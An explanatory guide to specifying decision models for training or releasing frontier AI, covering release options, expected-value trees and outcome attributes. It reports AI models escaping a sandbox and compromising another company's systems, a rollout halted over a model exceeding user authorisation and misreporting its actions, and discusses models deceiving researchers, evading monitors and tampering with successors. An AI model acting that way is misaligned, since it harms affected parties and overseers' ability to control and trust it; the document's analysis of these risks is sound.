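# How to specify a decision model for training or releasing a frontier AI model

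## What a decision model contains and why this choice is hard to model

A decision model explicitly states the options open to a decision-maker, the outcomes that may follow from each option, and the probability and value of each outcome. Anyone who has it can compute which option comes out best and see which assumption most affects the result. Engineers, doctors and regulators have long used these models for choices such as where to put a power station or whether to operate on a patient. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A company that develops AI, or a regulator with authority over it, can use a decision model to decide whether to train a frontier model, whether to let the company's staff use it, and whether to release it. Both the benefits and the harm may be large, and the analysis has to account for catastrophe, meaning harm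 above a level that the analyst sets in advance.

### From training to release

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text, images and audio, and a computer gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI risk, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

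Post-training then refines the model. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises outputs it does not. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A developer therefore makes a series of decisions about whether to train. It can stop before pre-training, before another round of reinforcement learning, or after a worrying test.

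A finished model can reach users in several ways, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open. Three points on it matter most:

- **Internal use.** Only the developer's staff and systems run the model. The most advanced systems often spend time at this stage before anyone outside sees them.
- **Hosted access.** Outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten filters, cut off a user or shut the service down.
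- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights. Anyone can copy, alter and run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

### The parts of a decision model

A decision model has five parts. The options are the courses of action. The uncertain events are what the decision-maker does not control, such as whether a terrorist group obtains help from the model. Each combination of an option and an event leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a value, in money or on some other common scale. Finally, a rule turns all this into a choice. The usual rule is to take the option with the highest expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. (There are rules that do without probabilities, for cases where nobody can defend a number.)

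Analysts often draw the first four parts as a decision tree, with a branch for each option and a fork wherever the outcome depends on chance. In an example with invented figures, the choice is between releasing a model and withholding it. Release brings the world $50 billion in benefits whether or not a catastrophe follows, but it carries a 0.1 percent probability of a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion. Withholding is assumed, for now, to change nothing.

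| Option | Event | Probability | Value ($ billion) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No catastrophe | 0.999 | +50 | +49.95 |
| Release | Catastrophe | 0.001 | −19,950 | −19.95 |
| Withhold | Nothing changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of release is 49.95 − 19.95 = $30 billion, against zero for withholding, so the rule favours release. But at a catastrophe probability of 0.3 percent, the expected value of release falls to 50 − 60 = −$10 billion, and the rule favours withholding. An error of 0.2 percentage points, far smaller than most people could notice in their own judgement, is enough to reverse the choice.

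Expected value in money treats a loss of $20 trillion as exactly 20,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Most people do not value losses that way. Economists represent this with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. Suppose someone with $10,000 can bet on a coin toss that wins $6,900 on heads and loses $6,400 on tails. The bet gains $250 on average. If the person's utility is the square root of their wealth, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. Declining the bet gives a utility of 100, while taking it gives either 130 or 60, an average of 95, so this person declines. Risk aversion means turning down a bet that is favourable on average because the possible loss would lower utility more than the possible gain would raise it.

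The same square-root rule makes little difference to the tree above. If the world has $100 trillion to lose, the rule lowers the value of release from $30 billion to about $29 billion, because even this catastrophe would destroy only a fifth of that total. The correction grows as the loss approaches the full $100 trillion.

### What it means to accept a risk

A decision model needs the tree because whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable can't be judged without comparing options. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues made the general argument in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and published it as a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981. People choose between options that each carry a bundle of risks, costs and benefits, and they accept a risk by choosing the option that carries it. Their choice depends on the available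 alternatives and on their values and beliefs, so no single number can express "acceptable risk" for a whole society.

The tree shows why. Full release at a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe had a higher expected value than withholding. Suppose there is a third option, release to vetted users only, which yields $45 billion of benefit at a 0.02 percent probability of catastrophe. Its expected value is 45 − 4 = $41 billion, which is higher than that of full release. A sensible decision-maker who would have accepted the risk of full release when the only alternative was withholding should now refuse it, although its risk and benefit are the same as before.

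The fixed limits that safety regulators use are best read as shorthand for a comparison of benefits and costs that a mature industry has already made. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The value of air travel and the cost of safer aircraft are roughly known, so the regulator need not compare them again for each new design. Frontier AI has no settled comparison that a fixed limit could summarize.

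Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that the definition of the problem, including which options and consequences the analysts consider, often determines the decision. For example, an analyst who leaves out vetted access has partly decided the case before estimating anything. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, argued that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of all who may be exposed to it, and a global catastrophe would expose everyone.

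### The general formula

If one developer withholds a model, other companies go on building theirs, and some probability of catastrophe remains whatever one developer does. In the tree, withholding changed nothing. The analyst therefore has to describe what would happen if the developer did not train or release the model, and measure both benefits and risks against that baseline. Benefits and harms also occur at different times, and most analysts give later ones less weight.

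In words, the value of an option is its extra benefits over the baseline, minus the extra probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss that a catastrophe would cause, with each year's figures adjusted for time. In symbols:

ΔV(a) = Σₜ dₜ × { [Bₜ(a) − Bₜ(0)] − [pₜ(a) − pₜ(0)] × L }

Here *a* is the option and 0 the baseline. Bₜ is the expected benefit in year *t*, and pₜ is the probability that the catastrophe occurs in that year. L is the loss if it does, including any later benefits it cuts off. For simplicity, L is the same for every option and year. The weight dₜ equals 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms lose weight. Σₜ denotes the sum over all years. A risk-averse decision-maker can use utilities instead of money.

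In the earlier choice between release and withholding, rival models might create a 0.06 percent probability of the same catastrophe even if this developer withheld its own. If release brings the total to 0.1 percent, it adds only 0.04 percentage points. The value of release relative to withholding is then 50 − 0.0004 × 20,000 = $42 billion, compared with $30 billion for the same model and safeguards if rivals posed no risk. Timing can matter as much. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a $50 billion benefit that arrives in ten years is worth about $37 billion today.

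None of this mathematics is new or difficult. But Ziosi and colleagues reviewed cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and several related techniques, and found that their suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Most developers instead set capability thresholds, which require specified safeguards once a model can do some dangerous thing. These thresholds involve no estimate of how likely harm is or how much a release is worth.

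### Why this choice is unusual

One reason for the gap is that no frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so analysts have no frequency to start from, as insurers do when they price storm damage from decades of storms. The lack of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence about a more capable model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the deeper problem is that analysts have not even anticipated many of the possible catastrophes, so they cannot assign them probabilities. Leaving an event out of a decision tree has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, so trees for frontier models will tend to understate the danger. Benefits can be left out too, but an unforeseen benefit is rarely as large as an unforeseen catastrophe.

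Capability also changes while the analysis is under way. A test measures a model only as it is on the day of the test. Developers go on fine-tuning models after release, and they and their customers add scaffolding, which is extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin for such improvements, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out. The baseline of what is already available changes too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, anyone may before long have access to whatever a developer withholds today, and an analysis that takes half a year could be out of date by the time it is finished.

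What other developers do may depend on the choice being modelled. A release may prompt rivals to hurry, and a pause may give them the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, gives this as the reason for a major change of approach. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what others did. The current version is based on the view that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. The argument may well be right, but it is also convenient for a company that would like to go ahead, and outsiders cannot easily check it because it depends on what rivals would have done. Attackers and defenders react too, so *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory's release decision as a game in which the outcome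 depends on who gets the newest model first.

A developer deciding whether to release a model collects part of the benefit as revenue but would bear only a small fraction of the cost of a catastrophe. If the company in the first tree earns $10 billion of the $50 billion benefit and can lose at most $500 billion, its entire worth, then at a catastrophe probability of 0.3 percent, release costs the world $10 billion in expectation but earns the company 10 − 0.003 × 500 = $8.5 billion. This incentive can distort a decision model even when everyone is honest, because every uncertain input leaves room for an optimistic estimate.

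Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the company commits to explaining publicly whether the benefits justify the risks. Its board and a separate trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway. The policy bars outside reviewers from holding a financial interest in the company, a condition its own executives probably could not meet. A regulator has no revenue at stake but depends on the developer for most of its evidence, especially about models the developer uses internally.

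This gets worse when developers are in a hurry. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that pressure to release reduces scrutiny. They add that AI now drafts some of the safety documents, which can read coherently even if no person has understood the argument in them. A decision model can also be produced without anyone understanding it, and precise figures may hide this better than prose does.

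An analyst who has listed the options and wants to use the formula must supply six inputs:

1. the attributes, meaning the kinds of outcome that count, such as deaths, economic loss or loss of human control;
2. the value of each outcome on a common scale, which gives B and L;
3. the conditional catastrophe probability, that is, the probability of catastrophe within a stated period if the decision-maker takes a given option;
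4. the marginal contribution, the difference between total risk with the option and total risk under the baseline;
5. the forgone benefit, the good that the world loses or postpones when a developer withholds, restricts or delays a model;
6. the weight of later years against earlier ones.

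## Listing the options, from not training to open weights

Before estimating any of these inputs, an analyst needs a list of options. The list should include more than releasing or withholding the model, because a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, and because a developer can give access to only some people or for only some purposes. To build the list, the analyst first marks each point at which someone has to decide, then describes what the decision-maker could do there.

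### Marking the decision points

Most frontier models involve five decisions:

1. whether to start a training run;
2. whether to continue or pause reinforcement learning;
3. whether staff may use the model;
4. whether the model may help build its successor;
5. whether outsiders get access.

Most of these usually come before release, and so does much of the risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because testing carries its own risk, the analyst should give "test it first" a branch in the tree rather than treat it as something that happens before the decision.

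A developer can start a training run now, start it later, train a smaller model or not train at all. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and whether to train new ones at all. Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't tell how many employees hold each view, but the report does show that people close to the decision regard both options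 as real.

A developer can pause reinforcement learning in several ways, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three. In August the company reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold and did smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behavior. It also paused many individual workloads until each met new security requirements, and gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems. One reason for these measures was that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level, which OpenAI defines as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal. The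 three pauses have different drawbacks and protect against different risks, so the analysis should list each separately.

A company's staff can use a model heavily even if the company never releases it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report described Model 2, an internal model that staff used for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it. This isn't evidence that Anthropic thought Model 2 too dangerous for the public, because the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. But an analysis that began at release would have missed the model. Anthropic was also less confident in this risk assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability.

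"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Inside the company, a model may work on valuable code and sensitive systems, people may try to steal its weights, and few outsiders could notice a problem.

Using a model to help build its successor is a form of internal use, but it needs a separate decision because its effects carry over into later models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk that people lose control of AI. According to The Straits Times, Amodei does not think models can do this unaided yet. But they already speed up the work. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

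The value of each decision depends on what the developer will do at the later ones. In an invented example, training a model costs $5 billion. There is an 80 percent chance that tests will show release to be worth $40 billion, and a 20 percent chance that they will show it to be worth −$100 billion. If the developer would withhold the model in the bad case, training is worth 0.8 × 40 − 5 = $27 billion. If commercial pressure would make it release the model anyway, training is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 − 5 = $7 billion. Analysts therefore work backwards from the decision about access to the decision about training. For each later decision, they should enter what the developer will probably do, which may differ from its stated policy.

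### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

Public discussion of the options has mostly concerned the last decision, access for outsiders. OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. At first it published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, gave research groups early access, and watched how people used the versions already published. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

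The approach had two weaknesses. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, so by November OpenAI could not have prevented much by holding back the original. OpenAI also could not undo a release once it had published the weights, so it could only decide whether to make the next one.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release, later set out the range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The gradient has six levels:

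- fully closed;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access through the developer's own interface;
- access through a cloud service or programming interface;
- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with the training data and code as well.

Each step towards openness makes it easier for outsiders to study and check the model, and harder for the developer to control misuse.

The gradient is still a good checklist, but it places every option on a single scale. Staged release doesn't fit well on that scale because it is a schedule that can pass through several of the other levels. The gradient also starts with a finished model, so it leaves out the earlier decisions.

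### Describing each option

Each option needs enough detail for someone to estimate its consequences. The description should cover who gets access to which capabilities, when access starts, which safeguards apply, and whether the developer can reverse the decision.

Two releases can use the same technology and differ only in who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, only to customers whom the US government had cleared. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the Trump administration had asked for the limit because of security concerns. OpenAI would send names to the government, which would give feedback. The company planned to expand the list the following week and hoped to make the model generally available within weeks. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic has also restricted access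 to selected organisations that look for software flaws. Access can also depend on nationality. Earlier in June, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models.

A developer can give access to only part of what a model can do by switching off tools, blocking requests about hacking, or selling a narrower product that runs on the model. It can also keep the model private and publish what the model produces. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Anyone can use a published proof without access to the model. When most of a model's benefit is scientific, publishing its results may preserve much of that benefit, although the developer then decides which problems get attention.

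A description should also state what each safeguard does and costs, because an analyst can't estimate either from "with appropriate safeguards." OpenAI's August statement is more useful. It describes automatic detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful systems. If those systems raise a top-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Internal use with this monitoring and internal use without it are different options, with different costs and presumably different probabilities of catastrophe.

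The starting time can be a date or a condition. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) improve. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article about Amodei's proposals, lists this pause among the company's voluntary steps. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. A condition serves that purpose better than a date, but it is harder to model because nobody knows how long the delay will last and a developer under pressure may relax the condition.

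Releasing open weights differs most from the other options because the developer can't recall the weights or monitor their use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that fixes reach only those who choose to install them. It concludes that test results should trigger restrictions at a lower capability level when a developer plans to publish the weights. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain that advice. The framework also gives reasons for openness. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals and others with sensitive data can run it on their own machines, and the largest models need so much computing power that the added danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

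Other options are only partly reversible. A developer can cut off a customer but cannot undo an attack the customer has already carried out. If a model helped build its successor, code and training data it produced may remain in the successor, even if nobody outside the company ever used either model.

A developer with a newly trained model that is good at hacking might start from a list like this, in which the details are invented:

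| Option | Who uses the model | For what | Main safeguards | Next decision | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store it | Nobody | Nothing | Weights in a locked system | In three months | Yes |
| Safety research only | 50 staff | Security and alignment research | Full monitoring | In 14 days | Mostly |
| Full internal use | All technical staff | Any work, including the next model | Full monitoring | Before the next training run | Not once it has shaped a successor |
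| Publish results | Selected staff | Proofs, designs and software repairs for outsiders | Expert review before publication | Every month | Not for published results |
| Vetted access | 100 organisations | Finding and fixing software flaws | Identity checks, filters, logs | In 60 days | Access yes, past harm no |
| General hosted access | Anyone | Anything the filters allow | Filters, monitoring | In 90 days, or after a serious incident | Access yes, past harm no |
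| Open weights | Anyone | Anything | Trained-in refusals, which users can remove | None for this model | No |

Several rows can apply at once, but the branches of a decision tree must be mutually exclusive, so the analyst combines rows into packages, such as full internal use together with vetted access. Three settings for each of the five parts of the description give 3⁵ = 243 packages. Most of these are pointless, and six or eight that differ in important ways are enough to begin with.

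### Whether public release should come before self-improvement

The table lists the options from closed to open, but a developer doesn't have to make the decisions in that order. Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagree about whether a model should help build its successor before the public can use it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general halt to AI development because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and does not want to lose the benefits. He proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement, under which a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Work on safety and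 security may use the new model from the start, according to Parekh.

The length of the wait matters because the wait recurs with every generation of models. If a generation takes 120 days and work on the next one stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. These are upper limits, since staff can keep working with older models.

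Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, favours a waiting period but would start it only at public release. No model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the data centre, where it would help shape the next model. Monitors that miss a user getting help with a biological weapon would also miss a group of AI agents tampering with a successor's training data. Developers could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research so that foreign rivals gained no advantage from it.

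Patel also argues that the leading companies, if left alone, would release less and less of what they have, because preparing a model for the public takes staff away from research, and a company stands to earn far more by being first to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) than by selling its current models. Under Patel's rule, companies would have to release a model to build on it.

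In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the core of the case as taking the smaller risk before the larger one. AdamYedidia finds the argument very convincing on the whole, but doubts that an uneventful period of public use would be good evidence that a model can safely build its successor. That doubt seems right, because although customers would test the model in many situations its developer had never thought of, few would ask it to design a training run, and Patel would let the public version refuse such requests.

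The argument is strong when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, because a model that deceives customers may deceive researchers too. It is much weaker for misuse, because hardly any of a company's employees will want to build a biological weapon, while a few among hundreds of millions of users might. A model can therefore be acceptable for research inside the company and still be too dangerous for general release. Which order is safer depends on which danger is larger for the model in question, and on how much its behaviour in public reveals about its behaviour in the laboratory.

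An analyst can enter both orders as packages without settling the dispute. They would have affected Anthropic very differently in November 2026, when its general releases were on pause. A 14-day wait would have let a new model start work on its successor after two weeks, but Patel's rule would have forbidden that until 90 days after releases resumed. A third package would count the waiting period from the day vetted outsiders receive the model. This would provide some independent scrutiny and expose the model to fewer malicious users than a general release would.

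### Testing the list

Planners can find gaps in the list by taking the option that looks best and changing one part of its description at a time, for example by having fewer users, fewer capabilities or a later start. They can also ask someone who dislikes that option what they would do instead. Planners easily overlook a late stop, such as OpenAI's in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of a new model over concerns about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Another option is to slow deployment while research continues, which the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

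The list should contain no dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Suppose a developer could delay training for six weeks and either repair security flaws in that time or repair nothing. If the repairs take nobody away from more valuable work, the idle delay is dominated and the analyst can delete it. A dominated option never changes which option has the highest expected value, but it can influence people who read the analysis. Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), a study of consumers, found that adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose a similar but better one, and that people tend to favour products in the middle of a range. Someone could therefore make an option look moderate by adding a more extreme one.

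Every option must also be within the decision-maker's power. A company can pause its own training but cannot choose "the whole industry pauses", so it should treat its competitors' reactions as uncertain events. Governments have different options. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A government can require better safeguards but usually cannot build them itself. An option that relies on a missing institution or an unfinished safeguard should include the time and cost of creating it, and the chance that the attempt fails. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, a presidential order had told US agencies to set up a system for vetting new models, but the system did not yet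 exist. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics called the result an improvised licensing regime.

Finally, each option should state the next decision: when it comes, what evidence will count, who decides, and what happens if nobody decides. Anthropic named January for its delayed training run and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but it gave no measure of that progress. OpenAI described the evidence it wanted before going ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run, but its August statement gave no date. The default matters as much as the date or the evidence, because a pause that ends unless someone objects will tend to be shorter than one that lasts until someone shows that the model is safe. An analyst who writes only "pause" cannot distinguish between them.

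Releasing open weights is an exception because the developer has no later decision to make about that model, so the analyst has to judge all of the option's future effects at the start.

### What it costs to leave out the middle

The invented figures from the first decision tree show how a missing option distorts the result. Full release brings $50 billion in benefits. Vetted access brings $45 billion, with one-fifth the probability of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. Withholding has a value of zero. The table below varies the probability of catastrophe under full release, with values in billions of dollars.

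| Catastrophe probability under full release | Full release | Vetted access | Choice without vetted access | Loss from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 41 | Release | 11 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 37 | Release | 27 |
| 0.25% | 0 | 35 | Tie | 35 |
| 0.3% | −10 | 33 | Withhold | 33 |
| 0.5% | −50 | 25 | Withhold | 25 |

Vetted access is the best option in every row, so an analyst who leaves it out always gets the wrong answer. At 0.1 percent, the analyst chooses full release and accepts a probability of catastrophe five times as high as necessary. At 0.3 percent, the analyst chooses withholding, and the world gives up $33 billion of expected value. The loss is greatest at 0.25 percent, where release and withholding are equally good. So when the choice between the two extremes looks very close, looking for a third option is likely to be worth more than refining the estimates for those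 two.

The best option depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how well the vetting works. With these figures, full release beats vetted access when the probability of catastrophe under full release is below about 0.03 percent, and withholding beats both when that probability is above about 1.1 percent. If the probability were 0.3 percent and vetting removed only a fifth of the risk instead of four-fifths, vetted access would be worth 45 − 0.0024 × 20,000 = −$3 billion, so withholding would be better.

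## Choosing which outcomes to count

The comparison of full release, vetted access and withholding put every outcome into dollars, but an analyst first has to decide which kinds of outcome to include. Someone who counts only expected deaths can't distinguish between some very different options. Deaths are still the obvious candidate, because nobody disputes that they matter and safety regulators in other fields have counted them for decades.

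### Two options with the same expected deaths

Suppose one way of releasing a model would lead to 800 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Another would cause no accidents but would carry a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth.

| | Many small accidents | Small chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the first year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in the first year | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
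| Who could learn from the event | Almost everyone | Nobody |
| Effect on later generations | Small | They are never born |

After the first few dozen accidents the developer could look for the cause and fix it, so the toll over ten years would probably be well below 80,000. Nobody can correct an extinction, which also prevents all later generations from living. How much that adds to the loss is a separate question of value.

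One common adjustment measures the social harm of an accident that kills N people as N^α. If α is greater than 1, a large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The extinction option is about 8 times as bad as the accidents at α = 1.1 and about 60 times as bad at α = 1.2, so the answer depends almost entirely on an exponent that nobody knows how to choose. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) found too little justification for any formula based on the number of deaths, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. For example, OpenAI's test models killed nobody when they escaped from their sandbox in July 2026, but the escape was evidence about what later models might do.

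There is also a good argument for leaving α at 1, since someone who dies in a large accident loses as much as someone who dies alone. It seems better to keep deaths as a plain count and add separate attributes for the other things that extinction destroys.

The public also cares about more than the death toll. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, describes a study in which Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people about some 90 activities and technologies, including whether each could wipe out a community or affect future generations. Respondents overwhelmingly saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic.

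### Tests for a set of attributes

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defined an attribute as a scale that shows how far an option achieves some objective. For example, the number of people killed within ten years is an attribute for the objective of saving lives. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969) described how to derive a list of attributes from a hierarchy. For a frontier model, the analyst might start with human welfare, divide it into health, wealth and freedom, and keep dividing until a person could measure each part.

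Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Decisions with multiple objectives*, a textbook first published in 1976, gave tests for the finished set. Four of them matter most here:

- The set is complete. If two options have the same scores and the decision-maker still prefers one, something is missing.
- Each attribute is measurable, so that someone can estimate what an option would do to it and judge how much a change matters.
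- No consequence counts twice.
- The set is as small as the other tests allow.

A fifth test is whether the analyst can break the problem into parts and judge a few attributes at a time. In the simplest formula Keeney describes, the overall utility of an outcome is a weighted sum, u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ, where each u is the utility of one attribute and each k is its weight. Every attribute needs its own utility scale and weight, so eight attributes require 16 judgements and 20 require 40. The sum is valid only if trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. This condition could fail here because extra wealth is probably worth less to people who have lost control over what happens to it.

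Some decisions pass all these tests easily. For a doctoral thesis, Keeney studied how a nurse at Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts ordered blood. Two attributes were enough, and the hospital could count both: the percentage of requested blood that it didn't have, and the percentage of blood that legally expired before anyone used it.

Choosing outcomes is harder for a frontier model. Deaths are measurable if the analyst states the period and whether indirect deaths count. Economic damage is also measurable, but it overlaps with other attributes. Government agencies often put a money value on lives saved, so a damage estimate that includes this value counts each death a second time. Adding a wrecked factory's lost future profits to its price also counts the same loss twice, because the price already reflects those profits.

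Damage to security mostly duplicates other attributes. An attack on a power grid matters because people die, businesses stop or an enemy gains power over the country. If the decision tree follows those consequences, the analyst can delete security as a separate attribute. Concentration of power and loss of liberty have to stay, because a government that used AI to watch everyone and remain in office permanently might kill nobody and even raise economic output.

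Benefits overlap too. A new drug adds to both knowledge and health. To avoid double counting, the analyst can enter the cure under health and only the remaining value under knowledge.

Completeness is the hardest test to pass, because people forget objectives they care about. In experiments on decisions such as choosing an MBA programme, most people at first listed fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant when shown a longer list. Several people should therefore write their lists separately before comparing them.

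### Proxies for the hard attributes

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a direct count, such as the number of deaths. A constructed attribute is a scale that analysts write to measure the outcome, with a description of each level. A proxy attribute is easier to measure than the outcome and tends to correlate with it. By the article's criteria, each attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A proxy is not direct, so the analyst should write down what it misses.

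The usual proxy for loss of control is a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets three tiers according to a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. In the top tier, the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The tiers don't account for people's dependence on the model. A much weaker system could be impossible to switch off if hospitals and banks could no longer work without it.

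Anthropic uses the automation of research as its measure of concentration of power. The company warns in its policy that AI able to do the work of large research teams might rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, though for now its tests cover only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. This measures how fast power might shift but not who would end up with it, even though the same acceleration would be far more worrying in one company than spread across ten countries.

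OpenAI's proxy for security is how well a model can attack computer systems. But defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a higher score could mean more security or less.

Liberty and privacy have the weakest proxies. OpenAI has not set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and relies mainly on monitoring for it after release. Counting detected campaigns misses the undetected ones and doesn't show whether any voter changed their mind. For privacy, an analyst can count exposed records, but then a leaked email address counts as much as a leaked psychiatric history.

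Healthy years of life are a good measure of a single treatment's benefit, though they exclude the reassurance of a quick diagnosis. The number of published proofs or papers is a poor measure of knowledge, because one result can matter more than a thousand others.

Many company policies don't define even a proxy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

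### Is losing control bad in itself?

An analyst can test whether an outcome matters in itself by imagining it without its usual consequences. Suppose AI systems permanently took over every important decision, but everyone stayed alive, healthy and rich. Someone who would still object values human control in itself as well as for its effects. Anyone who thinks nothing of value would be lost sees control only as a means, and should enter its loss in the model as an event that makes deaths or poverty more likely.

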